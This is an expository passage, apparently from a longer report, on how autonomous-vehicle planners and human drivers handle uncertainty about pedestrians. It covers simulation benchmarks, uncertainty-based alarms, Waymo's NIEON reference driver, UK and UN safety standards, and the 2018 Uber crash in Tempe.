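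A planner can avoid committing to one prediction. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that keep a workable response to each foreseen outcome until it is clear which one is happening. The plan begins with one shared stretch of driving, then branches for each outcome. The paper gives the everyday example of a driver who gets ready to brake near a crosswalk hidden from view.

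The shared stretch gives the car time to watch the woman at the kerb before it has to choose. As a rough example, suppose the car is doing 50 km/h, is 30 metres from her, and needs 19 metres to stop. It can continue for 11 metres, or 0.8 seconds, before it must either brake or commit to passing her. At 30 km/h it would need less than 9 metres to stop, so slowing down early gives it more time to watch her.

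*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a contingency planner that receives every predicted path with its probability. *CogDrive* (2025) combines a normal path, which follows the most consistent prediction, with a short emergency path that covers all the predictions.

Even these planners need a rule for deciding when doubt is resolved. Zheng and colleagues give a 95% threshold as an example. Under that rule, a planner would treat a 4% chance that the woman will step out as zero. They add that such a rule depends on the forecaster's calibration. The methods also cover only events that designers have foreseen, such as someone emerging from behind a van. For unfamiliar events, Zheng and colleagues found that developers rely heavily on testing, because formal guarantees are mostly limited to physical hazards.

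### Driving somewhere new

The early landmark in testing planners on unfamiliar roads is Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. They trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver in one simulated town. Each network k gives a candidate path y in scene x a score log qₖ(y | x), which is higher the more the path resembles what the expert would do. The planner then picks the path whose worst score is best:

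y* = argmax over y of [minₖ log qₖ(y | x)]

Suppose three networks score driving straight on at −1, −1 and −10, and a gentle curve at −5 each. Straight on has the better average (−4 against −5), but the cautious planner compares the worst scores (−10 against −5) and takes the curve. This works only if at least one network gives the dangerous path a low score.

The training town had no roundabouts. In simulated roundabouts, the cautious planner finished 42% of drives without an infraction, compared with 0% to 20% for earlier methods. Some of those earlier methods had scored almost 100% in a second town that resembled the training town. The cautious planner's rate of infractions per kilometre in roundabouts was not clearly lower than theirs, so its higher completion rate is only modest evidence of safer driving.

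Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crash scenes for each method and checked the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning sign, but a single network's own score was not.

More recent planners are much better at ordinary driving but still have trouble in new places. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on American and Singaporean data in 1,182 scenarios recorded in San Francisco and four German cities. Many of the scenarios were full of pedestrians and cyclists. Each planner received the exact positions of everyone in the recordings, so perception errors did not affect the results. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.

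| Driver | Score on familiar data | Score in new cities | Score in Munich | New-city scenarios without an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitates people) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 79% |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 89% |
| CaRL (trial and error) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 89% |
| Recorded human drivers | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 100% |

The three programs scored within four points of one another on familiar data, but their results differed more widely elsewhere. The imitator's score fell the most, and it had the most collisions. The rule-based planner collided no more often than CaRL but covered only about half the distance the human drivers did, so it lost much of its score by driving too cautiously. CaRL had the best overall score in the new cities, perhaps partly because its training rewarded much the same things as the test. In Munich,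 where complicated encounters with pedestrians dominated, it did barely better than the rule-based planner.

The human drivers' score of 100% for avoiding at-fault collisions is not a fair benchmark for the programs, because Canevaro and colleagues discarded any scenario in which the recorded drive included such a collision. They also relaxed several scoring limits, because the standard ones cut the human drivers' score from about 90 to 65 by penalising safe manoeuvres. The human scores show that the scenarios were drivable, but they do not measure how often people crash.

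Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, isolated the effect of unfamiliarity more cleanly by building pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but only one contained something new, such as an unusual obstacle or people walking in the lane. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. A rule-based program that they extended to cover the new scenes completed 95% of the altered routes, so the routes were not impossible.

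The worst results came from scenes that called for a new kind of behaviour. SimLingo, a vision-language model, hit people walking along its lane in 87% of cases. It often described a car or cyclist that was not there and followed that instead. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, several models failed to stop reliably. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that, in unfamiliar situations, the models tended to keep following the lane rather than stop or wait.

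One of the seven, PlanT 2.0, receives exact object positions from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. The drop is a very clear case of epistemic failure, because sensor noise can't explain it and better cameras would not have prevented it.

A low success rate does not measure how severe the failures are. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares methods trained in one simulated town and tested in four others, where three of the methods averaged success rates of 5.8% to 14.3%. Of these three, the method with the lowest success rate collided at about 5 km/h on average, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. Under the usual definition of risk, that difference in severity could matter more than the difference in success rate.

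### What the simulators leave out

Simulated traffic can make a car look worse or better than it is. In many tests, the other vehicles replay recorded movements and do not react, so they drive into a car that pulls out too slowly, where a real driver might brake. When Canevaro and colleagues instead used simple reactive drivers and replayed the human drives unchanged, the share of those drives without an at-fault collision fell from 100% to 78%, because the surrounding traffic no longer matched what the people had responded to.

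Missing people have the opposite effect. Most datasets come from sensors on a car, so they leave out anyone the sensors could not detect. If a van hid a person from the sensors, the simulated street has nobody there, and a planner that swings wide through that space is scored as safe. Canevaro and colleagues avoided this by using recordings from drones.

The images in CARLA are also only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simulator. They regard good performance there as necessary but not sufficient for safety on real roads. They tested research models, which lack the extra sensors and separate safety check that a company's full system may have. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how learned planners fail than of how often robotaxis fail.

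### Uncertainty as a warning

A car could compensate for many of these weaknesses if its uncertainty rose when it was about to fail. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained a driving program by self-play, among copies of itself. Half the copies earned an extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, which pushed those neighbours into situations they had not mastered. They estimated uncertainty by running the network five times with dropout.

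They then sorted about 113,000 simulated episodes by uncertainty, counting an episode as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate was 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth and 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. After a simple adjustment, the estimate also gave failure probabilities with an average error of about 1.4 percentage points.

This is good evidence that epistemic estimates help predict danger, whatever their faults as measures of ignorance. The result is less encouraging for using them to trigger an alarm. About 85% of episodes in the most uncertain tenth ended well, so an alarm covering that tenth would give nearly six false alarms for every correct one. Because the overall failure rate was at most about 3.6%, the alarm would catch roughly two-fifths of failures. The ranking also covers whole episodes, so it doesn't show how many seconds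 of warning a car would get.

Marvi and colleagues used uncertainty only to create harder training, so the finished program drives the same way however uncertain it is. On the main test, the harder training raised the share of episodes that reached the goal without a collision from 99.29% to 99.41%, but the overall collision rate also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%. The program did better than ordinary self-play on two datasets it had not trained on. However, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that large-scale self-play programs fail to adapt to traffic that behaves in unfamiliar ways, which is a reason for caution here.

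Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, did put uncertainty into the planning. Their system uses cameras to draw a map of the surroundings from above. For each point on the map, it estimates the probability p that the car can drive there, allowing for noise in the image. It then combines p with its entropy H, in bits, to give the point a safety score:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

A point with a 95% chance of being drivable scores about 0.82, while one with a 60% chance scores 0.50. The system rates each candidate path by its lowest-scoring point, so one doubtful point can lower the whole path's score. The formula also pulls low probabilities up towards 0.5. A point with a 20% chance of being drivable scores 0.42, so the system needs a separate rule to reject any path that crosses a point it classes as undrivable.

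On a set of difficult and safety-critical scenes, the system scored 59.70 out of 100 without the map, 66.55 with the map alone and 69.19 when it also used the map's uncertainty. Adding a term that encourages the car to follow its lane raised the score to 69.74. Human drivers scored 89.74. The map therefore helped more than its uncertainty, which still added 2.6 points with little downside.

Most of the benefit was in staying on the road. Before the lane term was added, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 95.8 with the uncertainty map and 95.6 without it. Ryu and colleagues included only aleatoric uncertainty and left epistemic uncertainty for later work, so their system has no direct defence against an unfamiliar obstacle that it labels as road with high confidence. They also tested it in a simulation where other road users do not react to the car.

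### Slow down, move over, stop or ask

Slowing down is the simplest response to doubt, and Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) measured its drawbacks in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. A simulated truck approached a junction where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. One version of the driving program learned to maximise its average reward, while another learned to maximise the average over the worse half of possible outcomes, which gives a rare collision more weight.

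To see why the two programs behave differently, suppose driving straight through earns 10 points nine times in ten and ends in a collision worth −10 the other time, while creeping through always earns 7 because the truck arrives later. Driving through has the better average, 8 against 7. But over the worse half of outcomes it averages only 6, against 7 for creeping, so the second program creeps.

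In light traffic, the first program collided in 10.8% of test drives and the second in 0.1%. The second took longer to cross, averaging 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8. Both programs estimated the chance of a collision, but the second gave it more weight. The crossing cars in the simulation ignored the truck, so the collision rates are far higher than real ones would be. The improvement is still large, and the second program achieved it without any information about what was behind the obstacle.

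Widening the margin delays the car less. A car that moves a metre away from a parked van has a better view past it and slightly longer to react. SUPER-AD similarly favours paths that keep clear of doubtful ground. But a narrow street may not have room for this, and moving away from one person can bring the car closer to another.

Stopping is safer only in the right place. Hoel and colleagues exposed the truck to crossing cars that were faster than any in its training, and had it stop whenever its ten networks disagreed too much. Collisions fell almost to zero, but more drives ran out of time because the truck waited too long at the junction. The truck stopped only if it could do so before the junction, because stopping in the middle could have caused more crashes. (Driverless taxis that stop in traffic can block roads.)

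In a second version of their system, Filos and colleagues had the planner consult an expert whenever its networks disagreed strongly, then retrain on the expert's answer. The planner's success rate rose as it collected more answers. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond at once. A person would probably take longer, so human help is better suited to a car waiting at unfamiliar roadworks than to one with a pedestrian two seconds ahead.

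### A thousand false alarms

All these responses need a trigger, and a good trigger is hard to build because real danger is rare. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of the dangerous scenes and goes off in only 1% of the safe ones. In ten million scenes, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. It would also go off in about 100,000 safe scenes, or about 1,100 false alarms for each dangerous scene caught.

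If a scene lasts ten seconds, the car raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes and meets a real danger once in 280 hours of driving. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | False alarms per danger caught |
|---|---|
| None | 1,111 |
| The alarm goes off in 0.1% of safe scenes | 111 |
| Two independent alarms must agree | 12 |
| One scene in 1,000 is dangerous | 11 |

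Requiring two alarms to agree greatly reduces false alarms in theory, but it lowers the share of dangers caught from 90% to 81%. The figure of 12 also assumes that the alarms make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they share a camera or training data. The last row is more useful in practice, because a car that turns on its alarm only in riskier places, such as beside parked vans near a school, gives far fewer false alarms for each danger it catches.

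Whether 1,111 false alarms are too many depends on how the car responds to each one. Suppose, as before, that hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000 and unnecessary hard braking a loss of 1, and that every dangerous scene would otherwise end in a collision. Braking hard at every alarm adds a loss of 1,111 from false alarms for every 1,000 it prevents, so the total loss would be slightly lower without the alarm. If the car only eases off the accelerator, at a loss of perhaps 0.05 each time, the false alarms add a loss of about 56. Easing off won't prevent every collision, but it lowers the total loss if it prevents more than about 6% of them.

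A car designed to detect nearly every pedestrian may brake for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking. This looks like a mistake to the passengers and the driver behind, but some of it is a reasonable response to a small chance of harm. If a car's predictions are perfectly calibrated and it brakes whenever it predicts a 5% chance of someone stepping out, it will brake unnecessarily about 19 times out of 20.

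Other needless reactions come from errors in what the car has learned. In *Fail2Drive*, two of the learned models slowed by about 10% on average when harmless objects stood near the road. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, apparently because it was placed like the traffic cones in the simulator's construction sites. On one of Canevaro and colleagues' empty roads, the Diffusion Planner froze. These reactions occurred in simulation, and phantom braking in production cars may have other causes, including false sensor detections.

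PlanT's reliance on cones also made it miss real obstacles. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's score there fell from 100 to 0, although it still received the exact position of every object. The same gap in training caused both needless swerves and missed obstacles. More varied examples could therefore reduce both errors at once, which changing an alarm's threshold cannot do.

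## Studies of human drivers facing the same uncertainties

Human drivers must trade progress against caution, as a planner does, but they rely on their eyes and have no lidar. Attentive drivers act to reduce their uncertainty, but after dark they can also drive towards a pedestrian without recognising that anyone is there. The extra-risk argument is therefore only partly right to assume that people handle this trade-off better than a planner because they understand the scene and slow down when something in it is unclear.

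### Looking before going faster

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the earliest experiments on how drivers handle uncertainty, in which Senders and colleagues had people drive in a helmet with a visor that closed and then opened again for up to a second. People drove more slowly when the experimenters kept the visor closed for longer. When the experimenters fixed the speed and let drivers open the visor themselves, drivers opened it sooner at higher speeds. Later studies found that drivers also accept less time without a view when close behind another car, and glance away from the road more briefly in bends.

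Engström and colleagues, half of whom worked at Waymo, explain such behaviour with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In their model, a driver compares possible plans for the next four seconds and picks the plan π with the lowest value of

G(π) = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is high when the driver expects to get what they want, such as a speed near the limit and no conflict with a pedestrian. Epistemic value is the amount the driver expects to learn. It equals the entropy of what they might see, minus the average entropy that would remain if they knew the true situation. The same subtraction measures disagreement in an ensemble.

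Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is behind a van. Moving to a position with a clear view would remove all of that uncertainty, an average gain of 0.72 bits of information. If a glimpse from the same position at dusk is right only 80% of the time, the average gain falls to 0.18 bits.

In the simulations, a car approached a parked vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with that 20% belief. It slowed down, then sped up again after about three seconds, when the space behind the vehicle came into view and turned out to be empty. When Engström and colleagues let the car move sideways, it shifted left in its lane, and the space came into view about a second earlier. They had not programmed either response separately.

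They then set the simulated driver's belief to zero while assuming that the true chance was still 20%. The driver kept its speed and stayed in the middle of the lane, because under that belief there was no risk to avoid and no uncertainty to resolve. Engström and colleagues compare this to a novice who has not yet learned how often people step out, and to an overconfident drunk driver. A person with such a false belief makes much the same error as the toy detector that gave a 99% probability that nobody was with the handcart.

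These are simulations of one idealised street, in which a hidden pedestrian can stand in only one place and always steps out. They show that weighing uncertainty is enough to produce this kind of caution, but not how many real drivers are cautious.

In *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied 796 real merges onto a congested Chinese motorway. They trained a network to predict each merging car's movements and measured which features its predictions depended on at each stage, such as the car's own speed or the gap to the car behind. The set of important features changed a lot at the start of a merge and settled towards the end. Wang and colleagues infer that drivers were seeking information until they were sure enough to go.

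That is an indirect way to infer what a driver is thinking, because the features that were important to the network may not be the ones the person was attending to. The pattern might also arise because a driver whose car is halfway across the line has few options left. The visor experiments are stronger evidence, since the experimenters changed the uncertainty themselves and observed how people responded.

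If people have an advantage here, engineers may be able to copy it. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) extends the model of Engström and colleagues to an automated vehicle facing hidden pedestrians. One addition makes the vehicle account for a possible pedestrian before there is any sign of one. The extended model's designers wrote its mechanisms explicitly instead of learning them from data because datasets often leave out such rare and dangerous scenes.

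### What people miss at night and in fog

In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night* (Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry, 2005), ten younger and ten older people drove a circuit on a closed road in Australia and responded as soon as they recognised a pedestrian. Drivers recognised 5% of pedestrians dressed in black when using low beams and facing glare from oncoming headlights. They recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective strips marking the moving joints when there was no glare.

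Those drivers knew they were looking for pedestrians, so people on an ordinary trip would probably do worse. Strips of this kind had the opposite effect in IIHS's braking tests, where a Honda and a Mazda did not slow for them. The human result for a pedestrian in black is as bad as almost any result in the detector benchmarks.

The poor light causes aleatoric uncertainty in what drivers see, but they could allow for it by slowing down. Leibowitz and Owens proposed in the 1970s that drivers fail to do so because darkness sharply impairs the vision they use to recognise objects, while the vision they use to steer still works well, so they feel in control. If that is right, a confident driver who has missed a pedestrian has failed in the same way that the extra-risk argument says learned systems do.

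By a rough calculation, a driver who recognises someone in dark clothing at 30 metres, responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only if travelling at about 45 km/h or less. At 90 km/h, the same driver needs about 82 metres to stop, so anyone driving at that speed on low beams on an unlit country road is relying on nobody being in the road.

The findings on fog are more mixed. In a 1998 simulator study, *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle found that people asked to hold a given speed drove faster as the scene grew foggier, because low contrast made their movement look slower. But the simulated fog reduced contrast equally at all distances. In 2012, Pretto and colleagues' *Foggy perception slows us down* tested fog that hid distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does, and found that drivers overestimated their speed and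 slowed down. The illusion therefore seems to favour caution, although drivers who slow a little may still be unable to stop within the distance they can see.

People also miss things in plain view. In *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles* (2018), Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern showed 56 adults a series of photographs taken from a driver's position and asked whether each scene was safe. The last photograph contained an unexpected motorcycle or taxi. Of those shown the motorcycle, 65% did not notice it, compared with 31% of those shown the taxi. The difference suggests that people, like detectors, are worse at finding what they don't expect, although judging still photographs is a poor substitute for driving in traffic.

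### Drivers who are not paying attention

All of those people were sober and concentrating on the task. According to the UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), human error was a contributory factor in 88% of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020. That figure is of limited use because it counts any error that contributed, including the ordinary misjudgements of careful people, and because an automated car that avoids human errors will make some of its own.

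Figures for impairment are more useful for deciding which human driver a learned car should have to beat. NHTSA attributes about 30% of American road deaths in 2023 to crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit and about 8% to crashes involving distraction. The distraction figure is probably too low, because police seldom have proof that a driver was looking at a phone. The problem is worse for fatigue, which police reports link to fewer than 2% of deaths, while the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that 17.6% of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021 involved a drowsy driver. The categories overlap, so their percentages cannot be added.

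If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, removing their crashes would lower the death rate per mile by nearly 30%. A car with a learned driving system whose death rate was 30% below the average driver's would then have about the same death rate as a sober driver. The same adjustment is harder to make for phone use. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites research showing that drivers who are not using a phone are more likely to be distracted by something else, so taking away the phone prevents fewer crashes than expected.

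*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a simulated driver with human drivers in two emergencies. In the more critical one, about 10% of the human participants collided without any noticeable reaction. The simulated driver crashed slightly less often than the participants did, perhaps because it could not be distracted.

### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

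Waymo designed its reference driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), to exclude inattention. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, describe it as a consistently attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population".

The model has to determine how soon such a driver would respond. A traditional approach assigns fixed reaction times, such as about 0.7 seconds for an expected event and 1.5 seconds for a surprising one. But reaction time depends on the situation as well as the person. Average response times to a braking car ahead ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across experiments, and 88% of that variation came from how closely the cars were following when the braking began. In head-on conflicts, a single reaction time may not even be meaningful. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator and real-world data, describes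 drivers who notice the oncoming car and then wait, partly because they are uncertain what it will do.

Waymo's researchers instead model drivers' reactions using surprise. A driver starts with an expectation, such as that the lane beside the van will stay empty, and assigns a probability p to each thing they might see. The surprise of seeing it is −log₂ p. If the driver thought there was a 1% chance of a person stepping out, seeing that happen produces 6.6 bits of surprise, while seeing an empty lane produces almost none. The driver acts once enough surprising evidence has built up to overturn the expectation.

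Nobody can measure a real driver's probabilities from crash footage, so the working version of NIEON relies on human analysts. For each recorded conflict, they mark the moment when the surprising evidence starts, T₁, and the moment when it has fully developed, T₂. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts the response time from a straight line:

response time = a + b(T₂ − T₁)

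Waymo estimated a and b from real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver's eyes were on the road. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.8, a driver would respond in about 0.7 seconds to a pedestrian who emerges within 0.4 seconds, and in 1.6 seconds to a car ahead whose braking takes 1.5 seconds to become obvious.

NIEON then brakes, or brakes and swerves. Its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes just over a quarter of a second. Waymo took these limits from human near-crashes too. The choice of manoeuvre has weaker support than the timing because earlier experiments mainly measured when drivers respond rather than what they decide to do (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025, *Looking for an out*).

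Waymo sets the benchmark for its own system, and it can also make that benchmark stricter by lowering a. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles. At 50 km/h, lowering a by a tenth of a second makes the reference driver brake 1.4 metres earlier.

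### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues tested Waymo's driving software in simulations of real fatal crashes. They requested the records of all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. In 72 of these, the software could replace at least one of the drivers. It never caused a crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the original one.

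In 39 cases, the automated system replaced the other driver, who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end impacts it could not avoid, and in another 20 it avoided any urgent conflict by driving normally. The remaining 16 conflicts called for hard braking or swerving, and Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON in the same 16.

| Type of conflict | Number | Avoided by Waymo's software | Avoided by NIEON |
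|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 | 10 |

The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's software and by 84% with NIEON. The software responded earlier, and NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact in three of its six collisions.

This is reasonable evidence that the software reacts at least as well as an attentive person once a conflict has started. The margin is only two crashes, though, and both were at intersections. In conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, where the extra-risk argument is strongest, the software and the attentive driver did equally well. The simulation included sensor noise and slow processing, but it could hardly include cases where the software fails to detect a pedestrian in a way nobody had anticipated.

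A larger limitation is that NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins. Until then, Waymo's software drives the car and determines the speed and position from which NIEON starts. In one Chandler case, this left the model with a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been travelling slightly below the speed limit. NIEON started at the speed limit and reacted too late to slow below the original driver's speed.

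The dusk scene makes the problem clearer. Suppose the person steps out 12 metres ahead and NIEON takes 0.7 seconds to respond. If it inherits a speed of 50 km/h, it hits her at about 48 km/h. If it inherits 30 km/h, it stops a little under a metre short. The reaction is identical in both runs, and everything depends on whether the driver had slowed down for the van. A comparison with NIEON cannot detect a car that should have been going more slowly, because both drivers would be going too fast. (Waymo cited a modelled attentive driver after a collision with a child in Santa Monica, stating in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph instead of under 6.)

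Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building a separate reference model for avoiding conflicts. Such a model would matter a lot, because in their results ordinary driving prevented more of the Chandler crashes than emergency manoeuvres did.

### Watching a car that rarely fails

People using driver assistance have a different task. They have to notice and correct the system's mistakes, often after many miles without one. The Tesla driver at Williston did not react, but he had apparently stopped watching the road, and an obvious remedy would be to make drivers look ahead.

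Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested that remedy on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Drivers supervised a car that steered and braked very reliably for half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in the way, and the automation did not respond. The experimenters had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

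Those drivers had their eyes on the conflict, like the model driver in NIEON, but their expectations were different. After half an hour in which the car drove well, they expected it to deal with whatever came up, and some of them went on believing this until it was too late. Reliable automation had produced in sober adults the same false certainty seen in the simulations of Engström and colleagues.

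Giving drivers a warning helps, but they need time to act on it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when the car prompted them, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average when they had been reading. At that speed a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 in the longest. The slowest drivers might have hurried in an emergency, but the results suggest that a Level 3 car must be able to drive safely for many seconds after it prompts the driver to take over.

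Regulators have nevertheless loosened the rules on supervision. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that driver-assistance systems may now overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, and on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel. The safeguard is a system that checks whether the driver is looking ahead, but looking ahead was not enough for more than a quarter of the drivers on the test track.

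These findings mean that a human supervisor is a weak defence against the rare errors of a learned system, and may become a weaker one as the errors become rarer. They do not show that a self-driving car is more dangerous than a person driving unaided.

### The driver in the law

Legislators have mostly avoided using the average driver as a standard. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer with them than without them. A car could meet the second aim and fail the first. If it had 20% fewer fatal crashes than the average driver, it would save lives but still be less safe than a sober driver whose rate was 30% below the average.

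The Department for Transport also uses "careful and competent" to describe the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. The department published draft principles for automated vehicles in June 2026, and the consultation document states that this standard is higher than that of the average driver. Members of the public in six workshops accepted the standard more readily once they understood this, but many found the phrase ambiguous.

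The draft defines a careful and competent driver by their behaviour. One of its principles requires vehicles to predict hazards and respond to them proactively, which is the part of driving that NIEON leaves out. *Automated vehicles* nonetheless suggests that an operator's "ideal human driver", who never gets distracted or tired, may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. The resemblance holds for reactions, but a driver who passes the van at 50 km/h has not been careful, even if they then react perfectly.

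Two other draft principles address problems with averages. A vehicle should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so less damage to cars could not offset more injuries to pedestrians. Any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. This makes sense statistically, but it means the decision to authorise a car depends on judgements about how it behaves in tests. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation was to run until 9 September 2026, with the final statement going to Parliament in 2027. The government cannot authorise any vehicle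 under the Act before that statement takes effect.

The new UN regulation uses almost the same words, a "competent and careful human driver", as a general concept. It is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations of the draft on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the draft would be blocked only if more than a fifth of them did. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, would let manufacturers compare their system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine the two approaches, giving preference to neither. A company could therefore rely on something like NIEON, as long as it explained how the model represents a driver who is careful as well as quick.

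An older UN rule, Regulation 157 from 2021, is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, it supplies two mathematical driver models for three types of motorway event. If the modelled driver could have prevented the crash, the automated system must prevent it too. The regulation also requires some caution in advance, by setting a minimum following distance. In the text that the legal research site Lexploria reproduces, a car at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, behind the vehicle in front. Regulators can write such a rule because the car can measure the gap. A rule for how fast to pass a parked van is much harder to write, because the right speed depends on how likely it is that someone is standing behind the van.

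## Investigations of crashes with pedestrians

An automated vehicle records what it detected, predicted and did, often to within a tenth of a second. After a crash, investigators can use the record to find where the error arose, which they can seldom do for a human driver. Accounts of this kind exist for crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica. In all three, the car detected the person before hitting her. A fourth crash, in Arizona, involved Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility.

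### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. A test operator was behind the wheel. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes it as the first pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle.

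The car had a lidar, eight radars and a ring of cameras, and none of them reported a fault. According to the NTSB, radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The table shows how the system interpreted her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
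| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were poor. The system predicted each object's path from its class and previous positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. Two positions a second apart would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road, but the system repeatedly treated her as a new object, each time a little closer to the car's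 lane.

Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could extrapolate such a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The uncertainty was mostly epistemic, since the sensors had collected enough information. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018, knowing what the software had to find. The newer version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company's engineers already knew about the danger. Their test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training covered it. In ISO 21448 terms, this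 was a known hazardous scenario. The perception system failed to classify the pedestrian consistently, but it discarded the earlier positions by design.

The crash also differs from the central case of the extra-risk argument, in which a system misses a pedestrian without any sign of doubt. Here, the system kept changing the pedestrian's classification for several seconds, which is a sign of doubt. But it made a single definite prediction from each classification, and the car did not respond until one of those predictions put an object in its path.

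Slowing slightly might have been enough to avoid the collision. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 cm) to be clear of the car, which takes about half a second at walking pace. The car covered the last 350 feet at an average of about 43 mph. At an average of 39 mph, it would have arrived half a second later.

### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before braking hard. The wait gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her that she needed to. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

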